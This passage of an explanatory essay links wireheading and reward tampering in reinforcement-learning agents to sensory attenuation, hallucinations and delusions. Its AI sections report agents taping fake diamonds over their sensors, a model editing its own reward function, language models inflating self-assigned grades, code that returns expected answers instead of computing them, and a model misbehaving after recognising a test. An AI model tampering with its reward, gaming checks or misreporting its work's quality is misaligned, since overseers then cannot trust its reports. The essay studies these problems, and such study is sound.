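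The remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. Flipping a switch might raise the reward it receives later, but that doesn't improve the plan's score under the current function. If the agent also foresees that a changed function would change its later behavior, it avoids the user in the grid, keeps its faulty function and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores this change in behavior when it plans does not avoid the user or touch the switches, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

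In the second version, the agent tampers with the reward function's inputs. It can see only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function works correctly, but its inputs are false.

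Input tampering is equivalent to using Ring and Orseau's delusion box, as the paper notes. The box alters observations between the inner environment and the agent. The tape on the lens likewise changes what the agent sees without moving the diamonds, just as a hand on a thermometer bulb changes the reading without warming the room. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function already gives full reward for a picture of diamonds.

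If the agent and the reward function share a camera, putting tape on the lens also blocks the agent's view, which it may need to see where it is going. If they have separate cameras, the agent can cover the reward function's camera and keep its own view, which makes tampering more attractive.

### Scoring beliefs instead of images

Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box was to define utility on the agent's learned model of the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a belief-based reward, which is computed from the agent's current beliefs about the world. Observations serve only to keep those beliefs accurate. This is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of preferring that the room be warm over getting a "warm" reading.

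Hibbard arrived at the idea partly by introspection. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that what people see in a film updates their model of a make-believe world, not their model of the real one. A short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), gives a similar explanation for why Hibbard does not become a methamphetamine addict. Hibbard's model of the world predicts that addiction would destroy things that matter now, such as health and family, and remove the motive to care about them.

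Suppose the agent in the grid can push a real diamond into the goal area, which works 80% of the time, or tape a fake one to its lens, which always works. It scores 1 if a diamond is in the goal area and 0 otherwise. It may also be able to rewrite its own model so that it believes the diamond is already there. The table gives the expected score of each plan.

| What determines the score | Push the diamond | Tape the lens | Rewrite the model |
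|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Beliefs, using an accurate current model | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Beliefs, using a current model that is 90% sure the tape creates real diamonds | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whatever the agent will believe later, using an accurate model it can edit | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent's model is accurate and the scoring still relies on it, the agent pushes the diamond, because it predicts that the tape would produce a full image but leave the goal area empty.

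The remedy fails if the model is wrong about the tape. Hibbard answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. Someone who takes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is true, but mistakes about sensors are harder to discover than most. The pistol reveals the error immediately and unmistakably, while the agent with tape on its lens sees a diamond, as its mistaken model predicted.

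*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems facing an agent inside the world it is trying to change, points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and so can't hold an accurate, detailed model of all of it. The agent also consists of parts that it or something else can modify, which is how the remedy fails in the last row of the table. If the score depends on what the agent believes, a false belief that it has a diamond scores as well as a real diamond and is easier to get.

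The solution to that failure resembles the one for the reward function. The agent evaluates future situations with its current model. An agent that does this, and ignores how a new model would change its later choices, has no reason to alter its model. But models also change through ordinary learning. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the numbers in the old order would reward the opposite behavior.

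When an agent learns its model by predicting what it will see, training favors keeping track of real diamonds only if they sometimes affect later observations. In the grid they do, because the first images are accurate and the agent can clear its lens by trying to add a fifth fake. If the tape were permanent, a model trained only on prediction could leave out the diamonds entirely and predict just as well. Beliefs about the world would then protect against tampering no better than images do.

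Another approach is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about a fixed goal that it can't observe. It then gains nothing by faking the feedback, and its only reason to influence the user is to get better information. It could still do harm to get that information, for example by interrogating the user by force. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to the goal, since the agent can't learn this from data without observing the goal. The same problem arises with the box and the camera, where somebody has to tell the agent that the number on the box is the one that matters.

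### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants it?

All of this assumes an agent that tries to maximize reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward usually won't produce one. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so training doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will have no particular urge to press it. It may even have a reason not to, much like Hibbard's reason for avoiding methamphetamine, since it can predict that pressing the button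 would turn it into a robot that cares about the button and leaves trash on the floor.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training maze, agents that look for red objects do as well as agents that look for reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but few of them care about it above everything else.

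Some learning algorithms provably converge on the behavior that earns the most reward, but Turner notes that the proofs require exploration that no real agent could survive. A person who never tries cocaine isn't drawn to it by how rewarding it would be.

Turner agrees with Cohen that AIXI would wirehead, and a later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Their remaining disagreement is about whether future training will produce agents that resemble AIXI in the way that makes it wirehead.

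In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answered Turner's argument with the example of an agent that has to do well in a long series of unfamiliar video games. The agent would have to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it "reward". Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to. This seems right for agents that have to discover new goals as they go, but less convincing for an agent that does one job, such as playing chess. Cohen concedes that such an agent may simply want to win.

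*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply to Turner by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner has also become less skeptical that language models could come to pursue reward. They learn about reward from text before they are trained with it, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. They may also have picked up the idea that clever AI systems chase reward, and act on it. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one.

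### Models that grade their own work

Language models often find unintended ways to pass a test, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers instead of computing them. Turner calls this specification gaming and doesn't count it as evidence that models pursue reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* similarly warns that this behavior doesn't reveal its own cause. A model might game a task because training rewarded cheating, or because it learned to be eager to please in conversations that gave it no chance to cheat.

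The boundary is not very clear, though. A commenter on Turner's later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, doubted that the distinction is a natural one. A robot hand that researchers trained in 2017 is hard to classify. It learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This exploited a flaw in how people judged success, but it also broke the link between the image and the grasp, much as a piece of paper breaks the link between the camera and the box.

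Direct tests of tampering are rarer. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. It did so occasionally, in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's prediction, at least for that model.

Africa and Ting (2026) made tampering much easier in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They had a model produce an answer and then grade it from 0 to 1, and in one condition they used the grade as the reward. If an honest attempt earns at most r on average, the model gives up at least 1 − r on each honest step compared with giving itself a 1. A model that could earn 0.2 honestly would give up 0.8.

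They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | an external measure of the answer |
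| Honest | yes | an external measure of the answer |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The last two conditions used identical prompts, so any difference between them comes from tying the reward to the grade. Africa and Ting subtracted the average external score from the average self-grade to separate inflated grades from better work.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Inflation on summaries reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so the models overrated their summaries even when doing so did not raise their reward. Control of the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Under Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

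Some of the inflation on summaries may come from the external measure, ROUGE, which counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so a model that rated it highly would appear overconfident. This can't explain the gap between Honest and Selfgrade, because both used the same measure.

Selfgrade did not reward good answers, which helps explain the low external scores. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, and Africa and Ting conclude that a model can do both at once.

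Turner could accept all these results. The models were trained with REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that Turner's essay covers. It makes an output more likely after that output earns a high reward. Here the output that earned the reward was a high grade, so training made the models more likely to write high grades, and they didn't need to understand what a reward was. The experiment is good evidence that training will produce an easy form of tampering when the model can discover it by chance, but it doesn't show that the models would look for another way to get reward if someone took the grade away.

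The experiment also did not include more capable models, which might have other motives. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even when they didn't affect its reward, for example to influence whether a company releases it.

### Reward and surprise

Reward maximizers and surprise minimizers are both vulnerable to wireheading because their objectives depend on a signal that the agent can change without changing what it stands for. Defining the objective on a model of the world helps both kinds of agent, but it fails when the model is wrong about the sensor.

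A reward maximizer may not know at first what its reward depends on, whereas an active-inference agent with preferences over readings does not have this uncertainty, because its designer has already made it prefer certain readings. In Cohen's example, this corresponds to making the agent care about what the camera reads rather than what the box displays.

The two arguments also differ in what the agent wants to learn. The cold-room agent already understood its thermometer and wanted to learn about the room, so the value of information gave it a reason to leave the thermometer alone. In the magic-box example, Cohen's agent holds up the piece of paper because it wants to learn how its signal works. An active-inference agent that was unsure about both its surroundings and its sensor would have reasons to keep the sensor accurate and to interfere with it at least briefly, as Ring and Orseau's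 knowledge-seeking agent might briefly try the delusion box.

They also differ in how much certainty they seek. Cohen's agent would go to great lengths to cut its risk of losing reward from one in a million to one in ten million. An agent whose preferences assign 95% probability to a "warm" reading, and which ranks its plans by risk and ambiguity, gains nothing by raising that probability further. This difference shrinks as the preferred probability approaches 100%. A surprise minimizer can also sometimes adapt to unwelcome observations by learning to expect them, whereas learning to predict a reward of 0.2 doesn't increase the reward.

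Language models may be partly surprise-minimizing. In 2026, some alignment researchers proposed that these models are better understood as minimizing prediction error than as pursuing reward, a view very close to active inference. On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the model holds it, as when someone picks up a glass of water because they expect to. A goal is an outcome that the model predicts and that depends on its actions.

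The proposal is partly meant to explain some odd test results. Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized a test as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. How often it did so depended on whether it took the test for a puzzle, a simulation or a trap. One might expect a model with fixed goals to pursue the same outcome in each case, whereas a predictor would do whatever fitted the kind of story it inferred it was in. By the same logic, a predictor might tamper with its own score because it predicts that an AI system in its position would do so, which is close to Turner's worry about models trained on text about reward-chasing machines.

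The claim that a system trained to predict will also act to minimize surprise needs more support. When a developer first trains a language model to predict text, the text is already fixed, so the model gains nothing by making later text easier to predict. Its outputs begin to affect its inputs only when it holds conversations or uses tools, and by then developers have usually trained it with rewards as well. The proposal also has no full mathematical model yet, and it is hard to reconcile with ambitions that seem unlikely to be achieved, such as a child's hope of winning an Olympic medal.

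## Turning evidence up or down inside the brain: movement and hallucination

An agent that tapes over its lens changes a signal before it arrives, but a brain can also change how much weight it gives a signal that has already arrived. For example, someone in the cold room could read "cold" on the thermometer, decide that the thermometer is unreliable, and go on believing that the room is warm. Brains seem to discount sensory evidence routinely when the body moves, and an influential theory holds that hallucinations arise in a similar way.

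### Weighting by precision

How much a signal counts depends on its precision, or estimated reliability. When uncertainty follows a bell curve, precision is one divided by the variance. Bayes' rule then averages a prior expectation and an observation, with their precisions as the weights:

estimate = (w_prior · prior + w_obs · observation) / (w_prior + w_obs)

Suppose the person expects the room to be at 20°C and the thermometer reads 10°C. If the expectation and the reading each have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, each has a precision of 0.25, and the estimate is 15°C. If the expectation has nine times the precision of the reading, the estimate is (9 · 20 + 10)/10, or 19°C. The thermometer still reads 10°C, but the person now believes the room is almost as warm as they expected.

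There are two ways to get from equal weights to nine to one. The person could trust the thermometer less, so that its standard deviation rises from 2 to 6 degrees, or trust the expectation more, so that its standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.67. The estimate is the same either way, but the person's confidence in it differs, and so does the surprise of the reading. With V as the sum of the two variances, that surprise is

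½ ln(2πV) + (observation − prior)² / 2V

| Weighting | Estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Surprise of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15°C | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Thermometer trusted less | 19°C | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Expectation trusted more | 19°C | 0.6 | 12.9 |

Trusting the thermometer less halves the surprise, because a bad thermometer is expected to be wrong. Trusting the expectation more makes the same reading more surprising. Discounting the evidence lowers surprise only when the evidence disagrees with the expectation. If the thermometer had read 19°C, trusting it less would have raised the surprise from 2.0 to 2.8. Even for the original reading, surprise starts to rise again once V exceeds the squared error of 100, because a model that allows for almost any reading gives each one a low probability.

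An agent that adjusts its precisions to lower surprise will therefore tend to give less weight to signals that contradict its expectations. This is sensible if the signals are unreliable, but the agent may have little besides those expectations to judge their reliability by.

In normal perception, the brain weights sensory evidence by its precision. In the rubber hand illusion, someone looks at a fake hand while their own is hidden, and starts to feel that their hand is where the fake one is. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (2022) explains that vision usually dominates because it is more precise than proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

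### Ignoring a limb that isn't moving

In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) argue that an active-inference agent could not move unless it discounted some accurate evidence. On this theory, the brain starts a movement by predicting the sensations the movement would produce. Reflexes then contract the muscles until the sensations match the prediction. But before the movement starts, sensory evidence correctly indicates that the limb is still. If the brain gives that evidence too much weight, it drops the prediction and the limb doesn't move.

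The formula above roughly illustrates the problem. Suppose the brain predicts that a hand will rise 30 cm, while the senses put it at 0 cm. If the senses are nine times as precise as the prediction, the brain's estimate is 3 cm, and the reflexes barely lift the hand. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the senses, the estimate is 27 cm, and the reflexes lift the hand most of the way.

Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that can press with a finger. It senses its own force through both proprioception and touch, but an outside force only through touch. One setting controls how far sensory precision drops as the agent expects to press. With the setting at 6, the agent pressed as predicted. At 2, where the senses and the prediction were about equally precise, it pressed with about half its maximum force, and the force kept shrinking as the setting was lowered.

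The theory may also explain why skilled athletes sometimes "choke". Paying close attention to a well-practiced movement raises the precision of the sensations it produces, which makes the movement harder to carry out. Brown and colleagues speculate that people with Parkinson's disease have similar difficulty moving because their predictions of movement are too weak to overcome evidence that the body is still.

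The drawback of discounting is that the agent becomes less sensitive to everything on the same sensory channel. In experiments cited by Brown and colleagues, people were worse at detecting touches from outside while they were moving, and sometimes as early as 400 milliseconds before they started.

This kind of discounting changes the world. The brain briefly gives too little weight to the evidence that the hand is down, and as a result the hand goes up. The senses and the prediction then agree because the prediction has come true, much as the thermometer and the expectation agree after someone lights a fire.

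### Pressing too hard

People can't easily tickle themselves, and sensations they cause generally feel weaker than identical sensations from outside. Researchers call this sensory attenuation. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues measured it by having six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. They told each person to press exactly as hard as the other just had, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force started at 0.25 newtons, grew by an average of 38% per turn, and had risen by 3.2 newtons after eight turns. The same effect may lead both children in a fight to honestly believe that the other hit harder.

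Another 12 people did the task alone. A motor pressed on their left index finger, and they then reproduced the force, either by pressing on that finger with their right hand or by using a joystick to control the motor. They were fairly accurate with the joystick but pressed much too hard with their right hand. Shergill and colleagues concluded that a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves.

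People may also misremember the force they are trying to match. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, dealt with this by comparing the direct presses with those that people made using a joystick or slider, since errors of memory should affect both equally. They combined new data with data from earlier experiments, including one from 2005 with 19 people with schizophrenia and 19 healthy volunteers. Their estimates imply the following:

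| Group (average age) | Direct press that feels like 2 newtons from the motor | How much weaker the person's own press feels |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample (28) | 3.2 newtons | 38% |
| Young adults (31) | 2.9 newtons | 31% |
| Middle-aged adults (52) | 3.4 newtons | 42% |
| Older adults (75) | 3.9 newtons | 49% |
| Healthy volunteers, 2005 (36) | 3.4 newtons | 41% |
| People with schizophrenia, 2005 (36) | 2.7 newtons | 27% |

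The people with schizophrenia discounted their own touch less, so they were more accurate than the healthy volunteers. Brown and colleagues point out that this difference is hard to attribute to medication or the general effects of a long illness, which would be more likely to make people worse at the task. But the groups were small, and the difference is only just distinguishable from zero.

Salamone, Enmalm and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference by another method in *Altered processing of self-produced sensations in psychosis at cortical and spinal levels*. They tested 35 people with psychotic disorders and 35 without, touching each person's forearm with fine filaments while either that person or an experimenter stroked the same arm. People without a disorder needed a firmer touch to notice the filament when they were stroking their own arm, while the patients needed about the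 same in both cases. This result was exploratory and barely reached statistical significance. The time nerve signals took to reach the spinal cord in the neck also differed less between self-touch and another person's touch in the patients, but brain scans did not show the smaller difference that the researchers had expected.

Sensory attenuation is well established, but researchers agree less about why it happens. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, lower precision makes the agent less certain how hard it is pressing but doesn't change its best estimate much. To explain why the force would then feel weaker, Brown and colleagues assume that people report the lower end of the range they consider likely. Two forces that both seem to be about 2 newtons would then feel different if one could plausibly be as low as 1.8 and the other as low as 1.2. With this assumption, the simulation closely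 reproduces the force-matching results.

Valè and colleagues call the assumption "seemingly *ad hoc*" and say it conflicts with other research on perception. They favor an older explanation, in which the brain uses a copy of its motor command to predict the resulting touch and scales down the sensation accordingly. Because those predictions are noisy, direct presses should vary more from one attempt to the next than joystick presses, and they did in every group. Shergill and colleagues also doubted that attention could explain the effect, since people were trying to judge the force as accurately as they could. Brown and colleagues, however, describe attenuation as a withdrawal of attention.

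The idea that attenuation exists to make movement possible faces another difficulty. In these experiments the right hand moves, but the weakened sensation is in the left finger, which is resting. It isn't obvious why moving one hand should require the brain to discount touch on the other. The experiments show that healthy brains turn down accurate evidence about their own actions, but the claim that they must do so to move still rests largely on simulations.

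Those simulations also suggest that discounting sensory evidence can prevent false beliefs. Brown and colleagues reduced the agent's sensory attenuation and made its higher-level expectations about 55 times more precise, so that it could still move. It then judged its own force more accurately, as people with schizophrenia do, but when it pressed its finger against its hand, it also inferred a nonexistent outside force pushing the hand back against the finger. It sensed less force than it had predicted, and both the sensation and the prediction were too precise to ignore, so only an opposing force could explain the difference. Brown and colleagues compare this to the delusion, common in schizophrenia, that someone else is controlling one's actions.

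### Hearing a tone that isn't there

A hallucination is a perception without a corresponding stimulus. On the strong-prior account, it happens when an expectation has so much weight that it produces a perception by itself. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) describes two ways this could happen. The expectation of a voice may be too precise, or the brain may give too little weight to the silence that contradicts it. The last two rows of the thermometer table show the same two kinds of reweighting, each of which moves the estimate to 19°C.

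Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tested the account by teaching people to expect a sound. They recruited four groups, which let them separate hearing voices from having a psychotic illness:

| | Hears voices | Doesn't hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Has a psychotic illness | 15 people | 14 people |
| Has no diagnosis | 15 people | 15 people |

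The people without a diagnosis who heard voices did so every day, and generally gave them a spiritual or metaphysical explanation.

The researchers first found the faintest tone that each person could reliably detect in white noise. Over 360 trials, they showed a checkerboard pattern and asked whether a tone had come with it. Participants answered by pressing a button, and held it down longer if they were more confident. The early trials usually included a tone at the person's threshold, so people learned to associate the tone with the checkerboard. Later, the tone was more often too faint to hear or missing. If someone reported a tone when there was only noise, the researchers counted it as a conditioned hallucination.

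All four groups had some conditioned hallucinations, but the people who heard voices had significantly more, whether or not they had a diagnosis. According to PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That's Teaching Scientists About Perception*, they were five times as likely as the others to report an absent tone, and 25–30% more confident when they did. The groups detected tones at their thresholds about equally well. They differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would normally notice it a quarter of the time, which is when an expectation should matter most.

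Powers and colleagues then fitted a model of learning to each person's answers. One of its parameters, ν, is the weight of the expectation relative to the evidence. At 1 they count equally, and above 1 the expectation counts for more. Suppose the checkerboard leads someone to expect a tone with 80% probability, but the noise contains no sign of one. In a simple weighted average, they would then put the chance that there was a tone at 40% if ν is 1, and at 60% if ν is 3. The fitted values of ν were significantly higher in the people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis. In the fitted model, people diagnosed with a psychotic illness were slower to recognize that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing, whether or not they heard voices.

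People might also press the button because they guess there was a tone, without hearing one. Powers and colleagues give two findings that count against this. Brain areas that respond to real tones were more active during conditioned hallucinations than when people correctly reported silence. The groups also differed in the part of the model that represents perception, but not in the part that turns perception into an answer. These findings make pure guessing unlikely but don't rule it out, since expecting or imagining a tone might activate some of the same areas.

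### Are expectations too strong or too weak?

The main finding has held up in larger samples, although the effect looks smaller in the general population. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran a preregistered version online with 447 people, using pictures of spiders or flowers instead of a checkerboard. People who were more prone to hallucinations in daily life reported hearing more tones that weren't played and relied more on their expectations. A difference of one standard deviation in proneness went with a difference of only about an eighth of a standard deviation in ν.

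Martin and colleagues also tested whether a threatening picture would strengthen the effect. Overall, pictures of spiders produced no more conditioned hallucinations than pictures of flowers. People with a stronger fear of spiders seemed to report hearing absent tones more often early on and less often later, as if they had learned and unlearned the association faster. This pattern does not fit the idea that threat simply makes expectations more rigid.

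Other recent work questions what kind of expectation is involved. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) notes that some experiments point to people arriving with a general expectation of hearing speech in noise, rather than responding more strongly to whatever the experimenter teaches them. Conditioning experiments also use plain tones. Most patients, however, hear voices that say unpleasant things, as Jacquet, Dondé and Bortolon (2025) point out in *Does negative voice content enhance strong priors and conditioned hallucinations?*

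*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, a modeling study from December 2025, treats a strong prior as slow learning, because someone who learns slowly keeps their old expectations despite new evidence. Models with slow learning failed the study's tests of whether they could account for hallucinations. The study also considers people who begin a task already expecting to hear something. If they learned normally, this bias should fade during the task, but in the data it doesn't. These results count against one version of the strong-prior account. They are less of a problem for Powers and colleagues, whose ν measures how much an expectation counts on each trial, not how slowly it changes between trials.

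The rival view is that expectations in psychosis are too weak. When people talk to themselves silently, the brain should predict the inner speech and turn it down, as it does with self-touch. If the prediction is too weak, the speech might seem to come from somebody else. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) finds evidence for both views. In favor of weak expectations, it cites a finding that patients who attenuated predictable touch less had more severe hallucinations, and a brain-imaging experiment in which the auditory cortex of patients with hallucinations responded less than usual to the unexpected presence or absence of speech.

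*Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (2020) observes that if a copy of a motor command counts as a kind of prior, the reduced attenuation found in schizophrenia by force-matching tests also supports the weak-prior view. So the same theory seems to require weak priors to explain why patients match forces more accurately, and strong priors to explain why people who hear voices also hear tones that weren't played.

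Many researchers resolve this by placing the two faults at different levels of the brain's model. Salamone and colleagues suggest that weak predictions close to the senses produce unexplained sensations, for which strong higher-level beliefs then compensate. Brown and colleagues' altered simulation had this combination, with too little sensory attenuation and overly precise higher-level expectations. Different people, or different symptoms, could also involve different faults. Powers and colleagues' results support separating symptoms, since ν was related to hearing voices and not to psychotic illness as such.

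A theory that allows expectations to be strong at one level and weak at another can fit almost any result unless it specifies the levels in advance. The dispute is still open, and a September 2026 review, *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events*, discusses both hypotheses. There is fairly good evidence that expectations contribute to at least some hallucinations, but it is much less clear that a single fault in weighting explains hallucinations in general.

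### Whether reweighting is tampering

Reweighting evidence and expectation can affect a perception much as a hand on the bulb affects a thermometer. The test for tampering was to change the quantity being tracked and see whether the reading changed. If the thermometer's reading falls by 10 degrees, the person's estimate falls by 5 degrees when the reading and the expectation have equal weight, but by only 1 degree when the expectation has nine times as much weight. If the expectation were infinitely precise, the estimate would not change at all, and anything that depended on it would stop responding to the room's temperature.

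But the signal itself still reflects the world. In Powers and colleagues' experiment, the people who heard voices could detect real tones about as well as anyone else, so their ears were supplying good evidence. They could in principle correct the error by giving that evidence more weight, whereas an agent that has overwritten its input has lost the evidence. Salamone and colleagues' results make this distinction a little less clear, because they suggest that the processing of self-touch may begin to differ as early as the spinal cord. But the sense organs in the skin are unaffected.

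No one chooses the change, either. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent blinds itself because it has compared plans and this one scores best. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, precision falls automatically as the agent expects to press, and the agent doesn't represent its own reflexes or plan around them. People in the force-matching task press too hard because they don't know they are discounting anything. Someone who hears an absent tone has usually done nothing to produce it, so a hallucination is closer to honest error than to tampering. Sensory attenuation is like wearing dark glasses, because the sensation is weaker but still rises and falls with the force.

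Hallucinations are also poor evidence that brains suppress sensory input to make life more predictable. The voices that patients hear are often hostile and distressing. If the cause is an overly precise expectation, the thermometer example suggests that surprise goes up, from 8.2 to 12.9. Surprise would go down only if the brain instead gave less weight to silence. The conditioning experiments measure the ratio between the weights on expectation and sensory input, so they can't easily show which weight has changed.

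The comparison does establish the narrower point that a surprise-minimizing system can stop responding properly to good evidence without altering its sensors. The weights it gives that evidence are part of its model and can be wrong like any other part. Sensory attenuation shows that healthy brains change such weights all the time.

An agent that could choose its own precisions would come closer to tampering. If it wanted a warm room and scored plans by what it would believe afterwards, it could raise its estimate of the room's temperature from 15°C to 19°C by distrusting the thermometer instead of lighting a fire. Scoring plans with its current model would remove this incentive, as it does for an agent that can rewrite its own beliefs. Distrusting the thermometer also wouldn't help an agent that wanted a "warm" reading, since the thermometer would still read 10°C.

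## How delusions hold out against evidence

Unlike a hallucinated tone, a delusion can last for years, even if the person who has it meets evidence against it every day. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Paranoid delusions are the most common kind. For example, a woman might believe that strangers on her bus are planning to attack her, even after hundreds of rides without an attack.

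She may seem to be protecting the belief, much as some of Ring and Orseau's agents protect their predictions by rewriting their input. Whether the comparison is fair depends on why the belief lasts. In *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) found 74 published accounts that offer some explanation of why delusions last, but only two focus on that question. The rest are mainly about how delusions begin.

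### From odd signals to a fixed belief

The explanation closest to surprise minimization starts from faulty prediction errors. Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith proposed a version in 2009. Philip Corlett and colleagues had outlined another in 2007, which they later revised in *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis*. Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013), in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, put the idea in terms of precision. In the woman's case, it goes roughly like this:

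1. Her brain gives too much weight to signals that mean nothing. A passenger's glance or cough seems important and calls for an explanation.
2. She finds an explanation. If the passengers are planning an attack, the glances make sense.
3. The new belief becomes very precise, and she interprets later evidence in its light. When someone smiles at her, she concludes that they are hiding something.

Even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly, her conclusion depends heavily on how much weight she gives each glance. Suppose she starts out putting the odds of a plot at 1 to 10,000, and each glance seems ten times as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't. After four glances the odds are even, and after six she is 99% sure. If each glance had seemed only 1.1 times as likely under a plot, six of them would have left the odds at about 1 to 5,600.

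Adams and colleagues compare a person with a delusion to a driver whose temperature warning light is too sensitive. The garage finds no fault, but the light keeps flashing, so the driver begins to suspect the garage, and then the guidebook that recommended it. To anyone who hasn't seen the light, the driver sounds slightly paranoid.

Like the theory of hallucinations, this account requires expectations to be both too weak and too strong. The woman has to trust her existing beliefs too little at first for the glances to impress her, and then trust the new belief too much. Adams and colleagues give the familiar answer that the second fault compensates for the first. Other researchers propose separate phases of illness, or a tendency for early interpretations to count for more than later evidence. Lincoln and colleagues find the general idea compelling but want to know which levels of the brain's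 model change, and by how much. They also ask why a general fault in weighting would produce one stubborn belief instead of many.

### Error signals and beads

Some evidence suggests that error signals are abnormal in people with delusions. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* describes an experiment in which healthy people and people with schizophrenia and delusions learned to predict which foods caused allergic reactions, while a scanner recorded activity in the right prefrontal cortex. In the healthy group, this area was much more active when a prediction was wrong than when it was right. The difference was smaller in people with delusions. Their brains may have responded to expected events as if they were surprising, but a weak response to real surprises would also shrink the difference.

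Corlett and Fletcher (2012), in *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, found a related pattern in healthy people. Those who reported more delusion-like experiences and beliefs had more unusual error signals. Critics have faulted some of these experiments, but Corlett and Fletcher (2015), in *Delusions and prediction error*, reply that even these critics found the overall evidence broadly supportive. These scanning studies are correlational, though, so they can't show that faulty signals cause delusions. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* adds that delusion-like beliefs about different things may be linked to different faults in learning.

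Researchers have mostly studied the step from signal to belief with the beads task. An experimenter shows someone red and green beads from a jar that contains, for example, 85% of one color and 15% of the other. The person has to say which color is more common as soon as they feel certain. According to *Active information sampling in health and disease*, people with delusions in the original study asked for fewer beads than both healthy people and patients without delusions. Psychologists call this jumping to conclusions, and *Cognitive Biases Questionnaire for Psychosis (CBQp)* reports that one-third to two-thirds of people with delusions do it.

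Deciding early isn't necessarily a mistake. If the jar is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly green, and the beads are split 85–15, two red beads in a row make it 97% likely to be mostly red. With a 60–40 split, they make it only 69% likely.

The finding has also weakened with time. In *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) graded the evidence in 16 meta-analyses. They found moderate-quality evidence that people with psychosis jump to conclusions, deciding earlier than healthy people by a medium-sized margin. But among people who already had delusions, this bias had little or no relation to the severity of their delusions. Some large studies have failed to find the bias in psychosis, according to *Psychotic-Like Reasoning Styles in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder?*

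In another version of the task, people keep seeing beads and can change their answer. Adams and colleagues point out that people with delusions revise their answer more readily than others when the new beads contradict it. This fits the idea that they give new evidence too much weight, but people who can't change their minds would be expected to do the opposite. The woman on the bus might easily give up a belief about beads and still keep her belief about the passengers.

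### Contrary evidence that doesn't count

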